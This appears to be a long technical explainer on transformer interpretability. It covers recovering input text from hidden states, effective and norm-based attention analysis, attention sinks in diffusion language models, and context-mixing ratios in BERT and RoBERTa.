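Injectivity means that only one text can produce a given vector, but it gives no practical way to find that text. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore designed SipIt, an algorithm that recovers the text using the hidden vectors at all positions of one layer and the model's weights up to that layer. They leave efficient recovery from only the last vector to future work.

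Suppose the vocabulary contains only "the", "river", "bank" and "shore", and the unknown text is "the river bank". Its hidden vectors are $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$.

1. Run the model on each of the four words alone. Only "the" produces $h_1$, so it is the first word.
2. Run "the the", "the river", "the bank" and "the shore", and compare the vector at the second position with $h_2$. Only "river" matches.
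3. Add each word to "the river" and compare the vector at the third position with $h_3$. Only "bank" matches.

This takes at most 12 tests, compared with 64 for trying every three-word text. For a 20-token text using GPT-2's vocabulary, the limit is about a million tests instead of $10^{94}$.

SipIt usually tests only a small fraction of the vocabulary because it uses gradients to choose which token to try next. It places an adjustable vector at the unknown position, moves it so that the model's output gets closer to the target, and tests the nearest token it has not yet tried. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, it found the right token after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary on average. On 100 GPT-2 texts of 20 tokens, it recovered every token in 28 seconds per text on average. Trying tokens in random order also recovered every token but took 3,890 seconds.

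### What carries over to BERT

SipIt works because each token in a causal model attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The vector $h_1$ depends only on "the", so the first word can be tested before the others are known. In BERT, $h_1$ also depends on "river" and "bank", so running BERT on "the" alone would give a different vector, and the correct word would fail the test. Without some other shortcut, one would have to test complete texts, and there are about $6 \times 10^{44}$ possible texts of ten tokens from BERT's vocabulary.

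The injectivity proof depends much less on causal attention. Nikolaou and colleagues prove that attention is analytic with or without the causal restriction. Their separating example also works in both cases, because the last position can always attend to every token. In BERT, every position can attend to the whole text, so the same idea should apply to each hidden vector.

Two parts of the proof would still need to change to cover BERT. The theorem covers models that normalise the input to each block, but BERT normalises after each addition, so setting all its weights to zero, including those in layer normalisation, would erase the input instead of carrying it through. Keeping the normalisation scale at one would probably fix this. The part of the proof about training would also need a new calculation for BERT's output layer and its loss, which covers several masked positions at once.

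An earlier paper, *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to the question of token identity. It proved that randomly initialised transformers are almost surely injective. According to Nikolaou and colleagues, this means that if two texts differ at some position, their hidden vectors at that position differ too. But the proof covers only the start of training. None of these papers proves that a trained masked language model is injective, and *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) describes bidirectional models as an open question.

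Even a complete proof that BERT is injective would show only that its hidden vectors determine the text BERT receives. If the input is "my dog is [MASK]", the vectors would determine that exact sequence, including [MASK], but not necessarily the word that [MASK] replaced.

### Why some recovery attempts fail

Słowikowski and Majewski tried a different search on GPT-2's final layer. Like SipIt, their method works from left to right and adjusts a vector at each unknown position. But it tests real tokens only after the adjustment has finished. It tries the nearest candidates in order and keeps the first that reproduces the target. If none does, it keeps the nearest one.

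The method recovered 66.9% of 10-token web texts exactly with up to 1,000 adjustment steps and 2,000 candidates per position, and 97.5% with 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates. Exact recovery requires all ten tokens to be right, so 66.9% corresponds to a success rate of about 96% at each position.

Słowikowski and Majewski credit the improvement to the wider choice of candidates, but they also doubled the number of steps. In a separate test with the number of candidates fixed at 2,000, doubling the steps to 2,000 brought exact recovery to about 84%. More than half of the gain may therefore come from the longer search.

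The most common errors involved "the", "and", "of" and the comma. Słowikowski and Majewski explain that such tokens have many close neighbours among GPT-2's embeddings, so a small error in the adjusted vector can make another token the nearest. They also report that 417 of the 542 wrong tokens began with a space. This alone shows little, because GPT-2 attaches each space to the word that follows, so most tokens in ordinary English text begin with one. They also found that names, technical terms and numbers were rarely wrong.

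These errors came from the search, not from missing information. SipIt's published code recovered all of the first 100 texts, while the new method recovered 73 with its standard settings and 96 with the longer search. Wrong answers were also easy to detect. When Słowikowski and Majewski ran the recovered tokens through GPT-2, the total error was about ten orders of magnitude larger for texts with a mistake than for correct ones. A different text with the same hidden vectors would have had an equally small error.

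Badger (2024), in *Masked Mixers for Language Generation and Retrieval*, got much worse results and concluded that attention loses most of the input. He compared small causal transformers, trained on simple children's stories, with "masked mixers", which replace attention with fixed learned weights. He started with random vectors at every position and adjusted them all together for 500 steps to match the final layer. He then converted the results to tokens with a pseudo-inverse of the embedding matrix, which approximately reverses the step from tokens to embeddings. This recovered little or nothing of the input from untrained transformers, somewhat more from trained ones, and nearly all of it from untrained mixers.

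Badger's search is much harder than SipIt's because it has to find all the tokens at once, without confirming any of them along the way. It also searches among arbitrary vectors, nearly all of which correspond to no token. Two inputs made of such vectors can produce almost the same output even when no two real texts do. And if attention gives a token a tiny weight, changing that token changes the output very little, which is enough for injectivity but may be too little to guide a 500-step search.

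Badger's search did worst on untrained models, even though random initial parameters are the simplest case of the injectivity theorem, where the proof needs no assumptions about training. Nikolaou and colleagues saw a similar contrast in GPT-2, where HardPrompts, an older gradient method, recovered none of the texts that SipIt recovered in full. Badger's experiment is therefore better evidence about how easily a particular search can recover the input than about whether the hidden states determine it. His mixers and transformers clearly differ in ease of recovery.

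Recovering BERT's input may require a similar joint search, because the tokens cannot be confirmed one by one. A trained map could give the search a better starting point than random vectors, and a single run of BERT would then check a complete guess.

### What injectivity leaves open

Injectivity sets no minimum on a word's share of a vector. In the earlier example with two-number vectors, the word's part could shrink from 1 to 0.000001, and "bank" and "shore" would still produce different results.

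Injectivity also doesn't show how easily someone could read the word from the hidden state. Encryption with a fixed key is injective, since otherwise nobody could decrypt the message, but the encrypted text looks like noise to anyone without the key. The success of a single linear map on BERT does show that the word is easy to read. An untrained transformer is injective too, so injectivity is not evidence of what a model has learned.

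The model may also leave surviving information unused. Nikolaou and colleagues took 10,000 different passages and ended each with the same request to complete "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The models all predicted "dog", but no two passages produced the same final vector. In Mistral 7B, the closest two were 3.5 apart. The final layer's vector at the last position is used only to predict the next token, yet it kept traces of the earlier passage that did not change the model's first choice.

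Sutter and colleagues showed how this can mislead researchers looking for an algorithm inside a model. A common test swaps part of a hidden vector between two inputs and checks whether the output changes as the proposed algorithm predicts. Researchers usually use only a linear map to pick out that part. Sutter and colleagues proved that with an unrestricted non-linear map, and under fairly mild assumptions, almost any model can pass the test for any algorithm that solves its task. One of those assumptions is injectivity, which means that every input has its own vector. A powerful enough map can then identify the input from the vector and carry out the algorithm itself.

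Experiments with randomly initialised language models confirmed this. The task was to work out which of two people receives something, as in "Anna and Tom met, and Tom gave a book to". The non-linear maps reached 100% on the swap test even though the models were untrained. Simpler maps were enough for trained versions of the same models, and they could be simpler still after longer training. Training made the information easier to extract, although a complex enough map could already extract it at the start.

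## Attention weights compared with the vectors attention adds

Even if a hidden vector determines the whole input, we still don't know which tokens shaped it. To find out, researchers have usually looked at attention weights. If a head at the position of "bank" gives "river" a weight of 0.6, it is natural to conclude that "river" supplies 60% of what the head adds to "bank".

That reading can fail in a long text because very different weights could give the same output. It can also fail in a text of any length because each weight multiplies a vector that may be long or short, so a large weight on a short vector may add little.

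### Different weights, same output

Brunner and colleagues proved that a head's output does not determine its attention weights once the text is long enough. A head's output at one position is $\sum_j a_j f(x_j)$, where $a_j$ is the weight on token $j$ and $f(x_j) = v_j W_O$ is its transformed vector. Value vectors have 64 numbers, so all the transformed vectors in a text lie in a space of at most 64 dimensions. A text of 122 tokens has 122 such vectors, so the weights can change in at least 122 − 64 = 58 independent directions without changing the output.

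The weights must also sum to one, which removes at most one direction and leaves at least 57. They must stay positive too, which limits how far they can move but removes no directions, because they all start above zero. They can move very little when a head gives nearly all its weight to one token. At BERT's maximum length of 512 tokens, there are at least 447 free directions.

A head whose value vectors have just one number shows how large the effect can be. Let the values for "the", "river" and "bank" be 1, 2 and 3:

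| Weight on "the" | Weight on "river" | Weight on "bank" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 2 |
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 2 |

The weight on "river" can be almost anything between 0 and 1, because its value is the average of the other two.

The proof assumes that the weights can be chosen freely, but a real head has to compute them from queries and keys. In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) pointed out that this requirement rules out many of the alternatives. A head's table of pre-softmax scores is the product of a query matrix and a key matrix, each with 64 columns, so its rank (the number of independent rows) is at most 64. The researchers trained a one-layer classifier on film reviews, took reviews of 66 to 128 tokens, and built 1,000 random alternative sets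 of weights for each. Every alternative required a score table of rank above 64, which the head could not have produced.

This experiment is weak evidence, because almost any random table has full rank. A head may still be able to produce a few alternative sets of weights, and Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude only that weights are more identifiable than the original proof suggests. Counting the free numbers supports that conclusion. With the keys and values fixed, the weights at one position depend only on a query of 64 numbers, and the output also has at most 64 free numbers, so one would normally expect isolated solutions, not a continuous range.

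A head's output and value vectors alone do not determine its attention weights. It is less clear whether a trained BERT head could have reached the same output with very different weights.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also tested a design that avoids the problem by enlarging the value vectors to 512 numbers and adding the heads' outputs instead of joining them end to end. The transformed vectors then stayed independent for texts of up to about 380 tokens. With keys of the usual 64 numbers, accuracy on the film reviews was 87.7%, compared with 80.3% for the ordinary design, although the larger value vectors also gave the model more parameters.

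### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. They call what remains effective attention:

$$a^{\perp} = a - \operatorname{proj}_{N}(a), \qquad N = \Big\{ d : \sum_j d_j f(x_j) = 0 \Big\}$$

$N$ contains every change of weights that leaves the output unchanged, and the projection gives the part of $a$ that lies in $N$. In the example with values 1, 2 and 3, all three sets of weights have the same effective attention of 1/7 on "the", 2/7 on "river" and 3/7 on "bank". These weights still produce an output of 2, but they sum to 6/7 instead of 1. In other cases, some effective weights are negative.

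Effective attention usually lowers the weight of tokens with short transformed vectors. The effective weight of token $j$ is $f(x_j) \cdot w$, where $f(x_j)$ is the token's transformed vector and the vector $w$ is the same for every token in the text. This product tends to be smaller when $f(x_j)$ is shorter, and it is zero when $f(x_j)$ is zero.

Brunner and colleagues tried the method on Wikipedia passages that Clark and colleagues (2019) had used to study BERT's attention. For texts with fewer than 64 tokens, raw and effective attention were identical, as the rank argument predicts. For longer texts, the two became less correlated as length grew. Raw attention peaked on [SEP] in the middle layers and on punctuation between layers 10 and 12, but effective attention had neither peak.

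Sun and Marasović (2021) tested the idea on a larger scale in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*. They fine-tuned BERT-base on five language tasks and computed effective attention with a singular value decomposition, which finds the directions that a matrix sends to zero. They used an existing image classifier to sort 1,000 attention maps by visual pattern. A vertical stripe means that most positions give heavy weight to the same token, usually [SEP] or [CLS]. A block means that attention stays mostly within one sentence. The table gives the percentage of maps with each pattern.

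| Task | Vertical, raw | Vertical, effective | Block, raw | Block, effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (entailment) | 27.9 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 32.6 |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 31.8 | 13.0 | 3.4 | 25.5 |
| QNLI (question answering) | 27.9 | 5.1 | 4.7 | 29.3 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 17.6 | 14.6 | 38.5 | 33.8 |
| STS-B (similarity) | 35.5 | 13.6 | 4.0 | 36.0 |

On four of the tasks, more than half the vertical stripes disappeared and blocks became much more common, but SST-2 changed little. Sun and Marasović also found that, at the [CLS] position in the final layer, effective attention shifted weight from [SEP] and punctuation to nouns, verbs and pronouns, except that the weight on [SEP] did not fall for SST-2. The weight on [CLS] hardly changed.

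The MRPC numbers are puzzling because the development examples average 58 tokens, and raw and effective attention should normally be the same for texts that short. Padding may be the reason. Programs often pad short inputs to a fixed length, and the limit here was 128 tokens. Including the padding in the calculation would create free directions that the real text doesn't have. The pattern classifier was trained on raw attention maps, so it may be less reliable on maps with negative weights. The shift away from [SEP] agrees with the Wikipedia results, but I would not rely on the exact percentages.

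Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, proposed a variant called efficient attention, whose weights still sum to one. In the example with values 1, 2 and 3, it gives each token a weight of one third. Their proof that efficient weights are never negative is wrong. For three tokens with values 1, −1 and 0 and raw weights 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the efficient weights are about 0.82, −0.15 and 0.33. These sum to one and give the same output as the raw weights, 0.97, but they are not a probability distribution because one of them is negative.

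### Weight times vector length

The other problem with weights is simpler and affects short texts too. In their 2020 paper, Kobayashi and colleagues pointed out that attention adds up weighted vectors, so a token's contribution depends on the vector as well as the weight. They measure it as

$$\lVert a_j f(x_j) \rVert = a_j \lVert f(x_j) \rVert$$

Suppose that a head gives [SEP] a weight of 0.8 and "river" a weight of 0.2. If the transformed vector for [SEP] has length 0.5 and the one for "river" has length 4, the contributions are:

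- [SEP]: 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4
- "river": 0.2 × 4 = 0.8

"River" contributes twice as much with a quarter of the weight. Effective attention would not show this. If the two vectors point in different directions, no other weights give the same output, so the effective weights stay at 0.8 and 0.2.

For all the heads in a layer together, Kobayashi and colleagues first add up what each head takes from token $j$, and only then measure the length:

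$$\Big\lVert \sum_{h} a^{h}_{j} f^{h}(x_j) \Big\rVert$$

The order matters because two heads can add opposite vectors, which cancel. The same approach extends to the residual connection and layer normalisation, which the 2020 analysis leaves out.

Norm-based analysis does not solve the uniqueness problem. In the example with values 1, 2 and 3, the weights 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give contributions of 0.2, 1.2 and 0.6, so "river" contributes most. The weights 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 give contributions of 0.4, 0.4 and 1.2, so "bank" contributes most, yet the output is 2 in both cases. Norms describe the sum that the head computed, while effective attention keeps only the part of the weights that can be recovered from the output. Critics of norms have separately tested whether a long vector also has a large effect on the model's prediction.

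### [SEP] and common words in BERT

Kobayashi and colleagues applied the method to BERT-base using the 992 Wikipedia sequences from Clark and colleagues. Each sequence consists of two consecutive paragraphs and has 122 tokens on average.

They first checked whether vector lengths vary enough to matter. Within a head, the standard deviation of the lengths averaged 22% of the mean. In the most variable head, in layer 2, lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. Most of this variation comes from the head's matrices. The vectors entering a layer vary in length by only about 12%, because layer normalisation has just rescaled them, but the matrices stretch some directions at least 1.8 times as much as others.

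Clark and colleagues found that BERT's heads often give [SEP] very large weights, although small changes in these weights hardly affect the model's predictions. They suggested that attention to [SEP] is a "no-op", an operation that does nothing. Because of softmax, a head's weights must sum to one even when no token is useful to it, and the head can put that weight on [SEP], which is present in every input.

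For [SEP], the rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69, so heads that give it more weight tend to have shorter vectors for it. The correlation was −0.34 for [CLS], −0.25 for commas and full stops, and only −0.06 for all other tokens. When Kobayashi and colleagues multiplied weight by length, the contributions of [SEP], [CLS] and punctuation were generally small.

Suppose a head gives [SEP] a weight of 0.9 and the other tokens share the remaining 0.1. If the [SEP] vector has length 0.5 and the others have length 5, the head's output has a length of at most 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.95. Without [SEP], it could be as long as 5. The residual connection adds the head's output to the position's existing vector, so a short output leaves that vector almost unchanged.

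Kobayashi and colleagues' results for [CLS] seem to conflict with those of Sun and Marasović, who found that effective attention leaves the weight on [CLS] intact. But Kobayashi and colleagues studied BERT before fine-tuning, while Sun and Marasović studied models fine-tuned on tasks that train the [CLS] vector to carry the answer. The two methods also measure different things, so only a test of both on the same model would show whether the results conflict.

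Vector length also depends on how common a word is. Kobayashi and colleagues rebuilt BERT's training data, ranked words from most to least frequent, and averaged each token's attention weight and vector length over all 144 heads. Frequency rank had a rank correlation of 0.75 with vector length, so rarer words tend to have longer vectors, but its correlation with attention weight was only 0.06.

Special tokens and punctuation, which are very frequent, account for part of this contrast. Without them, the correlation was 0.69 for length and 0.28 for weight. Among ordinary words, rarer ones also get somewhat more weight, but length is still much more closely related to frequency. This makes sense for a model that fills in missing words, since "the" occurs almost everywhere and gives little help in guessing its neighbours. An attention map of weights alone would leave out most of this difference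 between common and rare words.

### A check against human word alignments

None of these results shows that norms are more accurate than weights, because nobody knows the true contributions inside BERT. Translation offers an outside standard, because people can mark which German word corresponds to which English word, and researchers can compare these alignments with a translation model's attention.

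Kobayashi and colleagues trained a six-layer Transformer to translate German into English, using five random seeds. For each English word, they picked the German word with the largest attention weight or the largest vector norm. They compared these word pairs with human alignments using alignment error rate, which is zero for perfect agreement.

They also compared two ways of matching attention to English words. When the model has just read "a" and is about to produce "student", its attention can be matched to either word. In the early layers, attention mostly matched the word just read, and in the later layers it matched the word about to be produced.

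| Method | Word about to come | Word just read |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, average over layers | 68.4 | 68.5 |
| Norms, average over layers | 62.9 | 60.4 |
| Weights, best layer | 47.7 | 29.8 |
| Norms, best layer | 41.4 | 25.0 |

Norms did better than weights in every comparison. Their best score (lower is better) was better than that of fast_align, a standard alignment program (28.4), but worse than that of GIZA++, an older one (21.0). In a second model with eight heads per layer instead of four, the best-layer scores for the word just read were 38.7 for weights and 26.3 for norms.

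As with [SEP], the model often gives large weights to the token that marks the end of the German sentence, but this token's transformed vector is short. Alignments based on weights therefore leave many English words unaligned, and using norms recovers some of the missing links.

Changing which word was aligned, however, improved the results more than using norms. For the best layer, switching from the word about to come to the word just read lowered the error rate of the weights by 17.9 points, and switching from weights to norms lowered it by another 4.8. Finding the best layer normally requires the human alignments. For the word just read, choosing the layer with the largest average norm avoids this, and that layer also had an error rate of 25.0. For the word about to come, the same rule gives an error rate of 83.0.

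### Attention sinks in masked diffusion models

An attention sink is a token that draws heavy attention without carrying much meaning. In causal models the sink is usually the first token, which every later position can attend to. Masked diffusion models are a newer test case and are closer to BERT. They attend in both directions and start from a row of [MASK] tokens, which they fill in over many steps.

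In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models*, Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues (2025) studied three such models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: LLaDA, Dream and MMaDA. All three have sinks. MMaDA's mostly stay in place, but those in LLaDA and Dream often move from one step to the next. In Dream, which its developers built from a causal model, sinks tend to start at the rightmost [MASK] and move left as the text fills in. In LLaDA, they tend to fall on whitespace, punctuation and [MASK], and some last for only a single step.

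In *Revealing the Attention Floating Mechanism in Masked Diffusion Models*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026) also found that the high-attention positions shift across steps and layers. Together these positions absorb a smaller share of attention than the first token does in the causal models Llama and Qwen. The two studies' results differ on which tokens become sinks. Rulli and colleagues found that [MASK] made up about 37% of LLaDA's sinks, while Dai and colleagues found that it made up only about 2% of the high-attention tokens. Part of this gap may be because Rulli and colleagues looked for sinks in each head separately, while Dai and colleagues first averaged over heads.

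To test whether the models need their sinks, Rulli and colleagues blocked attention to the strongest ones in every head and layer. These are the shares of school-level maths problems (from the GSM8K benchmark) that each model solved:

| Model | No sinks blocked | 1 blocked | 5 blocked | 10 blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream | 82% | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| LLaDA | 76% | 75% | 73% | 55% |
| MMaDA | 54% | 53% | 54% | 37% |
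| Llama 3.1 8B (causal) | 85% | 2% | 2% | 1% |

Rulli and colleagues report that blocking one sink reduces the diffusion models' performance by under 1%, but Dream lost 3 points here. On a programming test it gained 4 points, which is close to the margin of error. Blocking one to five sinks therefore reduces performance only a little, but blocking ten can reduce it a lot.

Part of this robustness may come from the method. Rulli and colleagues used the previous step's attention map to choose which tokens to block, so when a sink moved, they may have blocked the wrong token. Softmax also redistributes the blocked weight to other tokens, and a text full of [MASK] tokens and line breaks has many that can replace the blocked sink. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) suggests that two-way attention and repeated steps also provide alternative routes for information.

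The small effect would also make sense if sinks added little to begin with. In *One Token Is Enough*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured the value vectors of 10,000 sink tokens and 10,000 other tokens in each of two models, LLaDA and Dream. The average length was 2.36 for sinks and 7.60 for other tokens in LLaDA, and 3.15 and 7.79 in Dream. A typical sink therefore needs about 3.2 times the attention weight of an ordinary token to contribute as much in LLaDA, and about 2.5 times in Dream.

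This is the same pattern seen with [SEP] in BERT, but in models about 70 times as large. The measurement differs slightly because Zhang and colleagues measured the vectors' lengths before applying the output matrix $W_O$, which can stretch some vectors more than others. The sinks' vectors are short but not zero, so a sink with a very large weight can still contribute more than an ordinary token.

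Zhang and colleagues then gave diffusion models a permanent sink, an extra token that every position could attend to but that could attend only to itself. In a model with 0.5 billion parameters, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, rose from 35.2% to 48.9%. At 1.5 billion parameters, it rose only from 59.5% to 61.3%, and scores on two of the eight benchmarks fell slightly.

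In another version of the smaller model, they fixed the extra token's value vector at zero in every layer. Whatever weight it receives, such a token contributes exactly nothing. If $s_j$ is the score of token $j$ before softmax and $s_0$ is the score of the extra token, the head's output becomes

$$\frac{\sum_j e^{s_j} v_j}{e^{s_0} + \sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

A large $s_0$ shrinks the head's whole output towards zero, so the head can add almost nothing. This version scored 48.8% on HellaSwag and stayed within about one point of the learned sink on all five benchmarks. The benefit of the extra token therefore doesn't depend on any content it passes on, even though an attention map would show it as one of the most important tokens in the text.

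## How much an attention block mixes and how much it preserves

Norms show how much each token adds to attention's output, but not how much that output changes the vector at the position that receives it. A contribution of length 2 from "river" would greatly change a vector of length 1 but barely affect one of length 30. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore extended norm-based analysis to the whole attention block in their 2021 paper, so that the context attention adds can be compared with the vector the residual connection carries forward.

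### An exact split

Before layer normalisation, the vector at position $i$ is the sum of one vector from each token through attention, the old vector $x_i$, and a constant. Layer normalisation is harder to split, because normalising two vectors separately and adding the results does not give the normalised sum.

The solution is to leave the divisor whole. Write the input to normalisation as $u = \sum_k y_k$. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so

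$$u - m(u) = \sum_k \big(y_k - m(y_k)\big)$$

The standard deviation $s(u)$ does not split in this way, but it doesn't need to. It is a single number for the whole vector, so every part can share it. Multiplying by $\gamma$ also distributes over a sum, which gives

$$\mathrm{LN}(u) = \sum_k g_u(y_k) + \beta, \qquad g_u(y) = \frac{y - m(y)}{s(u)} \odot \gamma$$

Applied to the attention block, with $u_i$ as the sum at position $i$, this becomes

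$$z_i = \underbrace{\sum_{j \neq i} g_{u_i}\Big(\sum_h \alpha^h_{i,j} v^h_j W^h_O\Big)}_{\text{context}} + \underbrace{g_{u_i}\Big(\sum_h \alpha^h_{i,i} v^h_i W^h_O\Big) + g_{u_i}(x_i)}_{\text{the token's own position}} + g_{u_i}(b_O) + \beta$$

The last two terms come from learned constants and belong to no token, so the comparison leaves them out.

The split is exact, but it describes only one run of the model. Deleting "river" from the sentence would remove its vector and also change the attention weights and the shared divisor. Value vectors also contain a learned constant, which the split counts as part of the contribution of whichever token receives the attention weight. Some of [SEP]'s apparent contribution may therefore come from this constant rather than from [SEP] itself.

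### The context-mixing ratio

Let $c_i$ be the context part of the split and $p_i$ the part from the token's own position, including both the residual connection and the token's attention to itself. The context-mixing ratio is

$$r_i = \frac{\lVert c_i \rVert}{\lVert c_i \rVert + \lVert p_i \rVert}$$

Take the two-token text "river bank", with one head and vectors of four numbers. Suppose that "bank" enters the block as (3, −3, 0, 0). The head gives "river" a weight of 0.8 and "bank" a weight of 0.2, and the weighted vectors are:

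- from "river": (0, 0, 1, −1), with length 1.41
- from "bank": (1, −1, 0, 0), with length 1.41

Context receives 80% of the head's attention weight but supplies only half of its output, measured by vector length. The residual connection then adds (3, −3, 0, 0) to the part from "bank", which becomes (4, −4, 0, 0), with length 5.66. The mixing ratio falls to 1.41 / (1.41 + 5.66), or 20%.

Normalisation divides both parts by the same number, here about 2.92, so the ratio stays at 20%. The learned scale $\gamma$ can change the ratio. If $\gamma$ is (1, 1, ½, ½), it halves the context part but not the preserved part, and the ratio drops to 11%.

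### What BERT and RoBERTa do

Kobayashi and colleagues measured the ratio in 32 models. These included BERT in several sizes, 25 copies of BERT-base trained from different random seeds, and two sizes of RoBERTa, a version of BERT trained for longer, on more text and without the sentence-pair task. The main test used the 992 Wikipedia sequences from their earlier work, with [MASK] in place of about 12% of the tokens. They compared five ways of calculating the ratio, averaged over all tokens and layers:

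| What the calculation includes | Example above | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 80% | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Norms of attention alone | 50% | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Attention weights, with an assumed equal residual | 40% | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Norms, with the measured residual | 20% | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Norms, with the residual and normalisation | 11% | 18.8% | 16.2% |

The 97.1% is less striking than it looks, because a head that spread its weight evenly over 122 tokens would give 99.2% of it to other positions. The assumption of an equal residual comes from Abnar and Zuidema (2020), who averaged the attention map with a map in which every token attends only to itself. Their method therefore caps the ratio at 50% for any model. In BERT-base, the measured ratio is well under half of what their method gives.

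The result hardly depends on the text. The BERT-base average stayed between 18.3% and 18.6% on film reviews, news with marked names, and sentence pairs from MNLI (a test of whether one sentence follows from another), although these texts average only 21 to 39 tokens. The 25 retrained copies averaged 17.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. Individual tokens vary far more, from 1.3% to 61.3% in the original BERT-base.

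### Why each block mixes so little

The residual connection adds attention's output to its input with equal weight. If the two vectors were equally long, the mixing ratio would be around 50%. The ratio is much lower, so attention's output must be much shorter than its input.

Kobayashi and colleagues first checked whether the value and output matrices shorten vectors. They combined the heads into one matrix, as if all heads used the same attention weights, and estimated how much it stretches a random vector. If its singular values (its stretching factors along perpendicular directions) are $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_d$, the typical stretch is

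$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_d^2}{d}}$$

A value below 1 means that the matrix shortens a typical vector.

| Model | Layers | Average stretch | Mixing ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 2 | 1.86 | 37.3% |
| BERT-mini | 4 | 1.24 | 26.4% |
| BERT-small | 4 | 1.31 | 27.2% |
| BERT-medium | 8 | 0.87 | 18.7% |
| BERT-base | 12 | 0.88 | 18.8% |
| BERT-large | 24 | 0.80 | 14.9% |
| RoBERTa-base | 12 | 1.30 | 16.2% |
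| RoBERTa-large | 24 | 0.94 | 19.7% |

Within the BERT family, models with more layers generally mix less per block, and their matrices stretch vectors less. RoBERTa doesn't follow either pattern. Its large version mixes more than its base version, and RoBERTa-base has a low mixing ratio even though its matrices lengthen vectors.

The matrices also account for only a small part of the effect in BERT-base. An output 0.88 times as long as the input would give a ratio of 0.88 / 1.88, or 47%, but the measured ratio before normalisation is 22.3%, so most of the shortening must happen when attention combines the vectors.

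One cause is the tendency of heads to put heavy weights on short vectors such as the one for [SEP]. A simple bound shows why a head may have little choice. Suppose the sink's vector has length $c_0$, and any weighted average of the other vectors has length at least $c_1$. To keep its output no longer than $\delta$, the head must give the sink a weight of at least

$$\frac{c_1 - \delta}{c_1 + c_0}$$

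With $c_0 = 0.5$, $c_1 = 5$ and $\delta = 1$, this lower bound is 73%. *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) proves a bound of this kind, which requires nearly all the weight to go to the short vector when $c_0$ and $\delta$ are small relative to $c_1$.

Averaging probably contributes too, although Kobayashi and colleagues did not measure it separately. The average of 100 perpendicular vectors of equal length is a tenth as long as each of them. Vectors from one BERT text are more alike than that, so averaging shortens them less.

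Normalisation lowers the ratio from 22.3% to 18.8% in BERT-base. The shared divisor cancels out of the ratio, and subtracting the mean removes only one direction out of 768, so nearly all the drop must come from $\gamma$. In BERT-base, $\gamma$ tends to shrink the dimensions where attention's output is mostly added more than it shrinks those that hold the old vector. In RoBERTa-large, normalisation makes almost no difference (19.8% before and 19.7% after), and later work found that the normalisation in the feed-forward block offsets the effect.

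### Masked positions and common words

The ratio tends to be higher in early layers than in late ones. In BERT-base its rank correlation with depth is −0.67, and in RoBERTa-base it is −0.98. *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It* (2024) found a similar pattern in the causal model Llama 2, where deeper layers change the hidden vectors less, except for the last layer.

[MASK] is an exception to the decline. In the middle and late layers of BERT-base, its ratio is 19% to 30%, compared with 15% to 20% for all tokens together. This fits the training task, since the model has only the context from which to predict a masked word. The other models and datasets also gave relatively high ratios for [MASK] in these layers.

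[CLS] takes in a relatively large amount of context in the late layers of BERT models of every size, but not in RoBERTa's. Kobayashi and colleagues attribute the difference to the sentence-pair task.

Common words also mix more than rare ones, meaning that their vectors take in more context relative to what they keep. In BERT-base, Kobayashi and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.54 between a word's frequency rank (1 for "the") and its mixing ratio. This agrees with the gradient-based finding that function words contribute a smaller share of their own vectors. People who build a sentence vector by adding up word vectors often give common words less weight. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that BERT reduces the weight of common words through mixing because normalisation prevents it from using vector length.

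The link with frequency is much less robust than the low average ratio. It is stronger in BERT-large (−0.71), disappears in BERT-medium (−0.02) and reverses in the three smallest models (0.19 to 0.42). Across the 25 copies of BERT-base, the correlation averaged only −0.36, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Kobayashi and colleagues suspect that only larger models have enough capacity to learn the pattern. They could not test the link in RoBERTa because they could not rebuild its training data to count the words.

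### From one block to twelve

An attention block preserves the vector that entered it, and after the first layer that vector already contains context. At layer 8, for example, most of what the block preserves at a [MASK] position may be information that earlier layers collected from other words. A mixing ratio of 18.8% therefore does not mean that 81.2% of a final BERT vector comes from its own word.

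As an illustration, suppose that each of BERT-base's 12 attention blocks keeps 81.2% of what it receives and that these shares multiply:

$$0.812^{12} \approx 0.08$$

About 8% of the final vector would then come from the original input. Low mixing in each block can therefore add up to strong mixing overall. The 8% is close to the 10.7% from Hidden Token Attribution, but this is partly coincidence, since the 8% is a share of lengths and the 10.7% is a share of sensitivity.

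By the same calculation, BERT-tiny would keep 39% after its 2 blocks and BERT-large only 2% after its 24. BERT-large mixes least in each block, but the mixing accumulates over more blocks.

However, shares of norms do not multiply, because lengths add up only when vectors point in the same direction. Suppose instead that each block's context is perpendicular to everything already in the vector. The length of the preserved part would then be $0.812/\sqrt{0.812^2 + 0.188^2}$, or 97.4%, of the output's length after each block. After 12 blocks, the length of the original input would be 73% of the final vector's length. Measured the same way as the mixing ratio, the original input would make up about 52% of the vector rather than 8%.

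Both calculations use one average for all tokens and layers and leave out the 12 feed-forward blocks. They also omit any information about "bank" that passes into "river" and later comes back. We therefore cannot use the ratios for single blocks to determine how much of the original word remains at the end.

### Removing attention heads

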